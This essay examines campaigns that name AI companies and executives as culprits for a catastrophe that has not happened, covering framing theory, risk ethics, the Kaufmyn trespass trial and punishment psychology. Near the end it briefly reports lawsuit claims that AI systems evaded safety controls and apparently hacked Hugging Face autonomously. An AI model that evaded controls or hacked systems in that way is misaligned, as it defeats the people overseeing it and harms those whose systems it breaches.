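# Naming AI companies and their executives as perpetrators when no victims exist yet

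## What does it mean to name a perpetrator before there are victims?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Some campaigners against it protest against the companies that build the most capable AI models and the people who run them. On 30 June 2025, members of PauseAI, an international group that wants to halt the development of such models, held a mock trial of Google outside its DeepMind offices in London. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* reports that they accused Google of breaking promises about testing and transparency that it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. But the harm they feared was much larger than broken promises. One protester, Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia, warned that AI would "kill you and your kids and every single person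 you've ever met". Nobody had suffered that harm, so the trial had an accused and a charge but no victim who could testify.

PauseAI conceded in *The Google DeepMind Protest*, its page announcing the event, that the AI models of the day were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction. Unlike campaigners against asbestos, who can bring a victim's widow to court, campaigners against AI catastrophe have to rely on a forecast. Some of them also use villain framing, which means presenting a problem as the doing of a named company or person who deserves blame.

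### What a campaign has to supply

Sociologists who study protest use "frame" to mean the account of a problem that a movement offers to potential supporters. In *Talking Politics*, Gamson (1992) identified three components of the frames that support collective action. Injustice is moral indignation, which Gamson argued requires people to be conscious of "motivated human actors who carry some of the onus" for the harm. Agency is the belief that people can change the situation by acting together. Identity is the sense of a "we", typically in opposition to a "they" with different interests or values. Without an adversary, Gamson argued, the target is likely to remain an abstraction, such as hunger, disease, poverty or war.

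Polletta and Chen (2011) describe the requirement as a clear "we" who suffer the injustice and an obvious "they" who are responsible for it. Villain framing can provide only the "they."

*Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) divides a movement's framing into three tasks. In diagnostic framing, a movement says what the problem is and who or what is to blame. In prognostic framing, it proposes a remedy and a plan for getting it. In motivational framing, it gives people who already agree a reason to act. Benford and Snow cite many studies in which movements identify the victims of an injustice and amplify their victimization. They think Gamson went too far in treating injustice as part of every movement's framing, since religious and self-help movements can often do without it. But they find injustice frames in nearly all movements that want political or economic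 change, and the campaigns against AI companies are movements of that kind.

All three tasks are difficult for catastrophic AI risk. The diagnosis lacks victims, and the cause is often abstract, such as a race, competitive pressure, or a technology that gets better at improving itself. The usual remedy is an industry-wide pause, which no single person can grant. Motivation may be the hardest task. In a study of the American nuclear disarmament movement that Benford and Snow summarise, activists who dwelt on the threat's severity and urgency came to feel less able to do anything about it, and they kept going by appealing to duty. Warnings that AI may soon kill everybody also emphasise severity and urgency.

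Accusing a company helps with much of this. It gives campaigners named people to blame, a building to protest outside, and a decision that could soon be changed. It still leaves them without anyone who has been hurt, and they have responded to that in two ways. One is to treat the danger itself as the injury. Guido Reichstadter, who went on hunger strike outside the AI company Anthropic in 2025, told Futurism that the companies were "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives". On that account, everyone alive is already a victim because they have been put at risk. The other is to accuse the company of a different wrong that has already happened, as PauseAI did in London.

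That substitution may narrow the range of remedies that look reasonable. Benford and Snow report some evidence that a movement's diagnosis has this effect. If the wrong is that Google did not publish a proper safety report, the obvious remedy is to publish one, and PauseAI did ask for timely reports and a clear account of who tests each model. But on the same page, PauseAI says its ultimate goal is a moratorium on frontier AI development. Google could meet all the immediate demands, and so fully answer the charge, while still building the systems that the protesters fear.

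It is also unclear whom to accuse. The nuclear disarmament groups quarrelled bitterly over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, the structure of world politics, or one or both superpowers. People can also be angry at a different party from the one they blame. Benford and Snow mention a survey of Dutch farmers who held the European Union responsible for their troubles but directed their anger at the Dutch government.

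### The accused and the accusers

Frontier AI companies train the most capable AI models. Five come up repeatedly in the protests: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and has Sam Altman as chief executive; Anthropic, which makes Claude and is led by Dario Amodei; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini and was led by Demis Hassabis when protesters addressed their demands to him; Mark Zuckerberg's Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI.

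PauseAI is the oldest of the main campaign groups. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. It has since gained chapters in many countries and a separate American organisation, PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore. PauseAI rejects lawbreaking. At a London march in February 2026, its British branch called on the chief executives to publicly support a pause, which PauseAI (2026) described as a first step towards binding international regulation.

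Stop AI grew out of a dispute over tactics. Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner had both been involved in PauseAI and wanted civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Reichstadter and Kirchner founded Stop AI in 2024 to end the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can do), and they protested repeatedly at OpenAI. The group says that it removed both men in 2025 and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence.

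Before Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco in March 2026, SFist (2026) reported the group's single demand, that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other lab does the same. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, mainly fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors. Sloan, a writer, joined the march because somebody could conceivably meet this demand, and would have stayed away from a march about the diffuse idea of "AI BAD".

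The demand is also rather forgiving. By asking for a conditional promise, the group accepts the companies' main excuse, that none of them can stop alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described that view as a growing consensus inside the industry. Under this demand, an executive who refuses is at fault for not offering to stop if rivals do. Reichstadter makes the harsher charge that the companies have no right to be doing this, whatever their rivals do. Protesters outside the same office can therefore be accusing the people inside of quite different things.

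QuitGPT, a consumer boycott of ChatGPT, took off in early 2026 after a standoff between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense ended with OpenAI making a deal with the department. Its organisers told the interviewer in *Raving Against the Machine* that they would stop once OpenAI's executives ended their donations to Donald Trump and to Big Tech political committees, and the company refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. Although these demands don't mention human extinction, QuitGPT belongs here because of its method and because its members have marched alongside groups that talk about extinction.

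Newer organisations have broader complaints. A former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion set up Pull the Plug in Britain in late 2025. The group wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops. Irreplaceable, an American group, launched in August 2026 to win federal legislation and "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI", as KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported.

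### Forms of accusation

The simplest way to name a perpetrator is to protest at the company's offices. By gathering there, protesters identify the culprit before anyone makes a speech. Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, reported that protesters did this at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day in November 2026 when its shares began trading. Within days, a 22-year-old, Elliot Callender, had begun a hunger strike there, which had reached its tenth day when Pho (2026) described it in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*. Protest of this kind requires no documents and no specific offence, so a passer-by may learn whom the protesters blame without learning why.

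The broken-promise charge is more like a prosecution. The charge is that a company has acted against a voluntary commitment, meaning a public safety promise that no law enforces. *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* reports that in August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of this over the release of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Such a charge is attractive because outsiders can check it against dated texts without settling any argument about the future. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, made a related accusation in September 2026, when AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him complaining that tech companies say one thing and pay lobbyists "to do the very opposite". He pointed to OpenAI's efforts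 against mandatory outside audits. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require.

Denormalization goes further than either. It aims to make an industry, and not only its product, socially disreputable, so that people hesitate to work for it, invest in it or appear beside its leaders. The boycott of ChatGPT somewhat resembles such a campaign. Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian and one of its driving forces, called OpenAI "a typical example of a big tech company showing no responsibility", according to VU Amsterdam's *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026). QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but *Cancel ChatGPT* (Farrant, 2026) notes that the figure includes people who shared boycott messages as well as people who cancelled subscriptions. It is therefore a better measure of how many people were willing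 to disapprove publicly, which is what matters to someone trying to denormalize an industry, than of how many customers OpenAI lost.

Campaigners can accuse one party while directing their demands at another. Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that a few hundred people marched through London on 5 December 2026 behind giant satirical heads of Musk and Zuckerberg. They were going to Downing Street to ask for controls that only a government could impose.

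### The objection that victims exist already

Many campaigners would reject the premise that AI has no victims yet. Ella Hughes, who organised the mock trial in London, told Loubser that "jobs are already being taken", and gave the example of German law graduates who struggle to find work because firms use AI for entry-level tasks. A picture-book illustrator at the London march in February 2026 carried a flag describing AI as "the thief of everything". Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports her saying that AI was scraping her community's work and replacing the people who made it. Other marchers talked about data centres and their water use.

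There is also a strategic argument for starting with present harms. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy, who works on coalitions for a political advocacy group, calls them "the things that people are feeling right now". The article argues that worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance may be the way to get extinction onto the agenda. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, sees the climate movement as a model. As Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* explains, climate groups made a global and distant danger tangible by tying it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution.

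The objection is right that people report losing work and income to AI, but they are victims of a different harm. The illustrator is a victim of copying and competition, and a law that paid her for her work would resolve her grievance without reducing the risk of extinction. Her case may make people angry at the same companies, but it isn't evidence that those companies are endangering everyone's life. The lack of a victim therefore remains a problem only for accusations about mass death, extinction and the lasting loss of human control. Present harms are relevant to that problem when campaigners use them to strengthen those accusations.

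### Two predictions

If Gamson is right, naming a villain should mobilize people. He expected indignation to follow when people trace undeserved suffering to selfish or malicious acts by an identifiable group, and resignation when they trace it to impersonal forces. (Psychologists make a parallel claim about the other side of the story, the identifiable victim effect: that people care more about one specific victim than about statistical ones.)

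Ketelaars (2016), in *What Strikes the Responsive Chord?*, offers some support. She compared who or what organisers blamed in their own texts with the answers protesters gave in surveys of more than 5,000 participants in twenty-nine demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. When organisers blamed a specific person or organisation, an estimated 35 per cent of protesters gave the same answer. The figure was 22 per cent for a general actor, such as "banks", and 13 per cent for an abstract cause, such as "the economic system".

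These people had already joined large, peaceful protests, so the result shows which accusations protesters share but not whether an accusation led them to protest. A less noticed result in the same data is discouraging for AI campaigners. With the type of culprit held constant, protesters at environmental demonstrations echoed the organisers' blame about 43 per cent less often than protesters against austerity did. Only four of the demonstrations were environmental, so the estimate is rough. But AI catastrophe is surely more like climate change than like a cut in student grants, so naming a specific villain may not make up for the harm being remote.

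The same theory also leads to the rival prediction that naming a villain alienates possible allies, because defining a "they" assigns people to it. By July 2026, Axios reported, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Some of them are potential allies for campaigners, since they share the worry and might press for change from within. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky dismissed the signatories, writing, "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* treated his remark as a charge of bad faith. The remark is fair to the chief executives who signed, but much less fair to an engineer who owns no company and cannot stop one. She may conclude from the protesters at the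 door that they regard her as part of the enemy.

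## Can anyone be blamed for a harm that has not happened?

Whether that engineer has reason to feel accused depends on whether her employer has already done something wrong. Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI thinks it has, because he considers putting people in danger a wrong in itself. Philosophers have argued about claims like this for decades, mostly using much smaller-scale examples.

### Risk as a wrong in itself

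Suppose a man plays Russian roulette with the gun pointed at a sleeping stranger's head, and it doesn't fire. The stranger wakes up unhurt and never finds out. Most people would say the man wronged the stranger, but it is hard to say how. Claire Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argued that exposure to a risk is itself a harm, even if no injury follows. Stephen Perry (2007), in *Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights*, disagreed, because a person who comes through a risk unhurt does not seem to have lost anything. John Oberdiek (2017), in *Imposing Risk*, argued that the wrong is a loss of autonomy. He compared imposing a risk to laying a trap, which takes a safe path away from someone whether or not they ever step in the trap.

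Oberdiek's version suits the campaigners best. On his account, everyone exposed to a grave risk from AI already has a complaint, without having to pretend they have been injured. The risk is also unusually hard to escape, because people cannot move away from human extinction as a family can move away from a chemical plant.

But the same reasoning seems to condemn almost everything. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm must be before others may impose it, if people have a right against being harmed. Sven Ove Hansson argued in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) that people have a provisional right not to be put at risk, which others may override when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that also benefits the people exposed. Driving roughly meets this condition, since pedestrians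 also ride in cars and ambulances, and an American's chance of dying on the roads in a given year is only about 1 in 9,000. AI development would meet it too if its risks were that small, its benefits went to the people at risk, and those people had some say in the rules.

### The driver who hits nobody

In 1976 Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams each published a paper called *Moral Luck* about how far blame should depend on things a person does not control. One of Nagel's examples is a drunk driver whose car swerves onto the pavement. He is reckless even if the pavement is empty, but if he kills a pedestrian he will face a much heavier charge for the same driving. Nagel thought this exposed a conflict between the belief that nobody should be judged for what was outside his control and the belief that the driver who kills is more to blame.

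Campaigners don't need to settle whether results affect blame, because a drunk driver who hurts nobody has done wrong either way. He is as guilty as one who hurts someone if results are irrelevant, and less guilty, but still guilty of driving drunk, if they matter, as they do in most people's everyday judgements. Extinction adds a practical reason for blaming early, since nobody would be left to do it afterwards.

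The comparison with drunk driving is weaker in two places. People know that drunk driving is dangerous because millions have done it and the police have recorded the deaths. There is no such record for AI catastrophe, so a charge of recklessness has to rest on argument and expert judgement. The timing is also less clear, because the drunk driver is already on the road, whereas PauseAI itself conceded that the models of 2025 could not cause mass destruction. At that stage a company may have been closer to a man building a car without brakes. He deserves some blame, especially if he has announced that he will drive it through the town, but he still has time to fit the brakes. A company can rely less on that excuse as its models become more capable.

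Williams's main example was a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to work in Tahiti. The painter cannot know beforehand whether he has the talent, and Williams argued that only success could justify his choice. A company that hopes to cure most diseases and accepts some chance of disaster is making a similar bet. But Williams also thought that a successful painter might still be unable to justify himself to the people he had wronged. Even if advanced AI turns out well, people who were exposed to the risk could likewise object that nobody asked for their consent.

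### What 80 million expected deaths means

Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that AI kills all 8 billion people on Earth. Multiplying the two numbers gives 80 million expected deaths. This is an average and not a forecast, because in this example either everyone dies or nobody does.

The figure exceeds the number of people who die each year from all causes, around 60 million. The probability would have to fall very far before the stakes became small, since even a chance of 1 in a million gives 8,000 expected deaths.

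An asteroid with a 1 in 100 chance of destroying humanity would carry 80 million expected deaths, but nobody would be to blame for it. To blame a person, we have to know what they believed. A scientist who has good grounds for thinking an experiment harmless is less to blame for running it than a colleague who privately puts the danger at 1 in 100. Intention also matters. A man who shoots at a crowd hoping to hit someone is worse than one who fires carelessly into the air, even if the chance of a death is the same. So does consent. A patient may accept a 1 in 100 risk of dying in surgery, but a surgeon who operates without asking has wronged her even if she recovers.

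The verdict on a company can reverse depending on what would happen if it quit. Suppose five companies together create the 1 in 100 risk, and one is thinking of quitting. If its departure would cut the risk to 0.9 in 100, its presence accounts for 8 million expected deaths. If its departure would instead raise the risk to 1.2 in 100, because less careful rivals would take its customers and staff, its presence prevents 16 million. In both cases, the five companies' combined risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Nobody knows the real numbers, and people who accuse or defend a particular company are usually guessing at them.

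### The companies' replies

Experts disagree about how likely the harm is. KQED reported that Stop AI's members often cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance that AI could "wipe us out" at 20 per cent. Many other researchers think the chance is far lower. A company might argue that it cannot be reckless about a danger whose size, and perhaps existence, is in dispute.

Campaigners answer that the executives have acknowledged the danger themselves. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, Connor Leahy of the advocacy group ControlAI cited a one-sentence statement from 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Its signatories included Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Altman has also described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In the same broadcast, Stop AI organiser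 Wynd Kaufmyn said of the chief executives, "They know that what they're doing is a risk to all of humanity".

This answer is good on what the executives believed but weaker on how large the danger is. A person who has signed a public warning cannot plausibly claim that the danger never occurred to him. But the 2023 statement gave no probability, and an executive can be wrong about his own technology or may talk up its power to impress investors. Leahy himself dismissed the companies' risk ratings as "marketing". He can fairly reply that an awkward admission deserves more trust than a reassurance, but a warning about extraordinary power isn't obviously awkward for someone selling the technology.

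Treating warnings as confessions also favors executives who stay silent. Mark Zuckerberg did not sign the 2023 statement, and it would be odd if that made him less blameworthy for building the same kind of system. Part of the solution is that people can be at fault for a risk they should have noticed. The law calls this negligence and generally treats it as less serious than recklessness.

The companies' appeal to benefits is stronger than campaigners tend to acknowledge, but it depends on a very optimistic assumption about how many deaths AI would prevent. If advanced AI would prevent nearly all of the 60 million deaths each year, a year's delay would lose nearly 60 million lives. Using that year to halve the risk of human extinction, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, would save 40 million in expectation, so going ahead would be better. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the delay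 would lose 6 million lives, far fewer than the 40 million it would save. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

Even if the expected benefits outweighed the expected harms, that wouldn't mean the public had consented to the risk. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* describes a press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, where the AI researcher David Krueger complained that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads" and that the public was expected to take it. Unanimous consent is too much to ask, since no power station would ever get built. But a public body licenses a nuclear power station, and voters can replace the politicians who oversee it, whereas AI companies have largely chosen for themselves how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. Governments have had the chance to stop them and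 mostly haven't, which is at best weak permission.

The remaining argument, which Anthropic has made most openly, is that a careful developer at the frontier is better than a careless one. This can justify a company's participation, as the example of the 16 million shows, but only if the company is safer than whoever would replace it and does not add more danger by speeding up the race than its caution removes. Five companies cannot all be more careful than one another, so the argument can excuse at most some of them. It also commits a company to stopping if its rivals do, so an executive who relies on it but refuses to promise a conditional pause should explain why.

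### Crimes that need no victim

Criminal law already punishes people for creating risks even when no one is hurt. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury. "Recklessly" means that the accused consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. New York has a more serious offence for creating a grave risk of death with depraved indifference to human life. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has no general offence of reckless endangerment, though it punishes particular kinds, such as reckless driving.

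Applying this definition to an AI company raises most of the same questions as the moral argument. The executives' warnings would help show conscious disregard. Whether the risk is substantial depends on the disputed probability of harm, and whether it is unjustifiable depends on the benefits and on what rivals would do. A prosecutor would also need to show that the company's conduct had already put people in danger. Proof that a model several releases away might do so would probably not be enough.

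Stop AI's members, by contrast, have approached the courts as defendants. They blockaded OpenAI's offices several times and planned from the beginning to plead necessity, a defence that excuses a lesser offence committed to avert a greater and imminent harm. Reichstadter invoked a "right of necessity" as he chained OpenAI's front doors on 22 February 2025, according to KQED.

California's standard jury instruction on necessity lists six requirements, which the defendant must prove on the balance of probabilities. The blockade meets some of them much more easily than others.

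| Requirement | How it applies to the blockade |
|---|---|
| An emergency threatening significant harm | Doubtful. Kaufmyn spoke of a credible risk of extinction within one to three years, not within hours or days |
| No adequate legal alternative | Weak. Protesters could use the public pavement, lobby legislators or go to court |
| No greater danger created than the one avoided | Strong. They chained the doors of an office that was closed for the weekend |
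| Actual belief that the act was necessary | Strong. Kaufmyn was ready to go to jail for it |
| A reasonable person would have believed the same | Mixed. Serious scientists share the fear, but few would expect a chained door to remove the danger |
| No substantial part in causing the emergency | Strong. The defendants were not building AI |

The emergency requirement had become harder to satisfy shortly before the trial. On 30 April 2026, the appeal court that covers San Francisco ruled against an animal rights activist who had pleaded necessity after entering farms. *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, by the law firm Duane Morris, explains that the activists' long preparations, including taking legal advice, counted against any claim of an emergency. Stop AI had also prepared well in advance.

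Campaigners could fairly object that this standard suits house fires better than slow catastrophes. If the point of no return is unknowable and may come years before the deaths, an emergency in the ordinary sense might begin only when it is too late to act. But this objection doesn't show that the protest helped avert the harm. The doors were locked on a Saturday, so the protest can hardly have delayed much research. Reichstadter later defended the blockades by telling KQED that they had "gotten attention around the world". Publicity may be a good reason to protest, but it averts a catastrophe only if many other people then act.

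### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for around forty years, was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in the city. She did not deny the blockade. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS* (9 June 2026), the protesters locked a chain across the front door and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. Kaufmyn and the others refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain.

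The jury convicted her of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she was sentenced to fourteen days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and was fined and ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the business interference charge because of First Amendment concerns, though Democracy Now! still listed it among her offences in August.

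It is unclear whether Begert allowed the jurors to acquit on grounds of necessity. When the trial opened on 1 June, Mishaan planned to argue for the necessity defence but had no ruling yet. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer science professor who has long warned about AI, then testified for Kaufmyn. His testimony suggests that the jury heard at least some of the case about risk, though the jurors may not have been instructed that his evidence could excuse her. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), an Israeli news report, described the jurors as unpersuaded that the fear justified breaking the law. However, Kaufmyn had guessed that the trial would take about ten days with the necessity defence and less without it, and she had been convicted by 9 June.

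The defence had also wanted Altman to testify. A member of the defence team served him with a subpoena in November 2025, and his lawyers tried to have it thrown out. A judge left the matter to the trial judge, and the court quashed the subpoena in December. On the first day of the trial, Kaufmyn still hoped to reissue it and said that calling Altman would be "more than appropriate" if the judge allowed the necessity defence. Neither Gazetteer SF nor the San Francisco District Attorney reported that Altman testified.

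The guilty verdict doesn't show what the jurors thought about the threat of extinction, although Stop AI had promoted the case as the first time a jury of ordinary people would be asked about it. Jurors who were certain that AI would kill everyone in 2028 could still have convicted Kaufmyn because she had lawful alternatives, or because chaining a closed office would not help. If they had no instruction on the necessity defense, they might have had to convict her whatever they thought of AI. Jurors don't give reasons for a guilty verdict, so nobody can tell which of these happened.

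The jury decided that Kaufmyn had trespassed, obstructed and refused to leave. None of the four offences required proof that she had endangered anyone. The District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, also read more into the verdict than this, saying it rejected the notion that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end".

Civil courts may be a better place to argue about the danger itself, though they too can refuse to hear about it. In Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, the judge barred Russell from discussing extinction or catastrophe, weeks before he testified for Kaufmyn (NTD, *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*, 2026). On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. According to Nagle's *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (2026), they want to freeze frontier development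 because of cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. Hetzscholdt, in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026), considered the suit's evidence of AI systems evading safety controls credible but its claims about existential threats speculative.

Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI, alleging inadequate safeguards. Holtzclaw (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, linked the case to the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta can therefore cite a past incident in court. The nonprofits can cite incidents too, but part of their case concerns a catastrophe that has not happened.

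### "Perpetrator" or "endanger"?

Stop AI accused OpenAI of the "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on Earth" in a statement quoted in Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*. This is the wrong charge, because attempted murder requires an intention to kill and there is no good evidence that any of these executives wants people to die. Kaufmyn suggested from jail that they expect to upload their minds and become immortal, but that is a guess about motive, and the case against them doesn't depend on it.

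It is inaccurate to call AI companies or their executives "perpetrators" of human extinction, because a perpetrator has already done the harm, and extinction may never happen. The word can be accurate for a wrong they have already committed, such as breaking a promise, if the accuser can prove it.

"Endanger" is a much more accurate word. It requires no victim and no wish to do harm, and it fits the moral complaint about imposing risk without consent. Anyone who uses it is claiming that the danger is real and that the company's present work adds to it, and should be ready to defend both claims. A campaigner can make the narrower claim, which is hard to deny, that executives who signed the 2023 warning are building a technology they themselves think could kill everyone and have not asked everyone's permission.

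## Does a named wrongdoer make people angry when no victim can be shown?

A campaigner could be right that Sam Altman is endangering everyone on Earth and still not make a passer-by angry. In Gamson's account, indignation requires both a victim and a wrongdoer. Some psychology experiments have tested whether people punish more harshly when they know who the wrongdoer is, and others have tested whether people give more when they know who the victim is. The wrongdoer and the victim can each be identified or not, which gives four cases.

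| | The speaker names a victim | The speaker names no victim |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker names a wrongdoer | A newspaper identifies a drunk driver and the cyclist he killed | A protester accuses Altman of endangering everyone |
| The speaker names no wrongdoer | A charity shows a photograph of one sick child | A report warns that AI could cause mass death |

Campaigns that accuse AI companies belong in the top right cell. Most of the research is on the bottom row, where psychologists have studied what makes people donate, with far fewer experiments on the top row.

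The right-hand column also does not separate cases where the victims are anonymous, like the unknown customers of a dishonest bank, from cases where nobody has suffered yet. Researchers have mostly studied anonymous victims. No published experiment seems to have tested whether naming a company makes people angrier about a catastrophe that has not happened, so campaigners have to infer an answer from similar cases. Those cases suggest that naming a wrongdoer can make people angrier when they already have reason to be angry, but give much less reason to think that a name can create the anger.

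### Punishing a number

Small and Loewenstein (2005), in *The Devil You Know*, used a game played for money. Each player could share money with the group, which benefited everyone, or keep it and gain at the sharers' expense. Sharers could then spend their own money to reduce a selfish player's payout. Some learned that player's number before deciding how much to spend, and others learned it only afterwards. The number gave them no useful information about the person, but those who knew it beforehand punished more and reported more anger. The difference in anger statistically accounted for the difference in punishment.

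Loewenstein and Small had used the same method to study generosity. In an experiment described in their paper *The Scarecrow and the Tin Man*, players who still had their $10 could share it with anonymous players who had lost theirs. Players who drew the recipient's number just before deciding gave more than those who drew it just after. The researchers proposed that feelings of any kind are stronger towards a particular person than towards somebody not yet chosen. If so, naming OpenAI might provoke more anger than naming "the AI industry", even among people who know nothing about OpenAI.

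But the punishment game did have victims. Blanke and Twardawski explain in *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment* that the players doing the punishing had lost out through the selfishness of the person they punished. The experiment therefore belongs in the top left-hand cell of the grid, with the most vivid victim possible. It shows that a definite target makes people angrier when they already have a grievance, whereas someone who accuses an AI company usually has to supply the grievance as well.

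The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied a similar idea to public fears in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (2007). He called it the Goldstein effect, after the official enemy in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He thought it helped to explain why Americans worried much more about terrorism, which they could associate with Osama bin Laden, than about climate change, which had no comparable villain. The comparison cannot show whether putting a face on AI risk would have the same effect before anyone is harmed, because bin Laden's followers had also killed nearly 3,000 people in one morning.

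### When a name helps the accused

*What's in a Name?* (Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir, 2019) found that people blamed an accused person less when they saw the person's first name, the opposite of what Small and Loewenstein would predict. In three experiments, 3,988 Israelis read about a case of alleged sexual harassment in which the two people involved told conflicting stories. Only some of the readers saw the first name of the accused, and they thought the accused more credible and more moral. In the first experiment, fewer of them thought that harassment had taken place, and in the second, fewer supported measures against the accused.

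Naming the victim brought no similar benefit. In the third experiment, a woman who said she was willing to make her name public fared worse than one who preferred to keep it private. The researchers varied whether each party was identified, which is the closest anyone has come to testing every combination of named and unnamed wrongdoer and victim, though only for a case in which both people exist.

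Blanke and Twardawski list several other studies with similar results, including an experiment by Baron and Ritov (2009), who expected people to punish identified offenders more but found that they wanted to punish them less. Lewinsohn-Zamir and colleagues (2017) found the same leniency for minor offences such as littering and breach of contract.

Blanke and Twardawski think the contradiction depends on who is punishing. In their view, a victim focuses on the harm, so knowing who caused it gives the victim a target for anger. A bystander is more interested in why the person did it, and a name or photograph makes that person easier to understand and even to pity. Experiments by Tehila Kogut (2011) fit this explanation. People who imagined themselves as the victim wanted to punish an identified wrongdoer more than an anonymous one, while people given no role to imagine wanted to punish the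 identified one less.

To test the idea directly, Blanke and Twardawski planned an experiment about pickpocketing, in which readers are either the person robbed or someone who only hears about it. In September 2024, Conry-Murray (2024), in *Punishing Offenders*, accepted the plan for a peer-review scheme that approves studies before researchers collect any data. No results seem to have appeared since.

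There is some reason to doubt that victims and bystanders react in opposite ways. *The Importance of Unfair Intentions and Outcome Inequality for Punishment* varied what the offender intended and what happened. It found that victims punished more harshly than bystanders, but it found no difference in kind between the two. If both groups respond to the same things with different strength, naming the wrongdoer might have a weaker effect on bystanders rather than a reversed one.

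Bystanders do punish wrongdoers. In an experiment reported in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, one player entrusted money to another, who sent back half, a quarter or none of it. An onlooker could then pay to punish the second player. Onlookers punished less often than people who had lost out themselves (an effect size of 0.81, which psychologists call large) and spent less on it (0.65). But they still punished stingy players more than fair ones, even when they had to do it secretly and so could not teach anyone a lesson. Most of the experiments here also suggest that bystanders are less punitive than victims, though *Morality in the anthropocene*, a review of moral behaviour online, claims that people are most punitive when they are mere bystanders.

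### The paper that seemed to settle it

Gino, Shu and Bazerman (2010), in *Nameless + Harmless = Blameless*, addressed this question more directly than anyone else, and their answer was bad for campaigners. They reported five laboratory studies in which people judged somebody else's unethical behaviour. They claimed that people thought the behaviour worse, and were more willing to punish it, when its victims were identifiable and also when it happened to turn out badly. People would therefore be more lenient towards a wrongdoer with no identifiable victims and no bad results, which is roughly the position of an AI company accused of risking human extinction.

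This 2010 paper is no longer reliable evidence. Harvard revoked the tenure of its lead author, Francesca Gino, in 2025, after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. In a project called Many Co-Authors, Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in their joint work. Max Bazerman says in the entry for this paper that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all five studies and that he never had access to the raw data. He therefore cannot vouch for the data, though this doesn't show that anyone falsified them.

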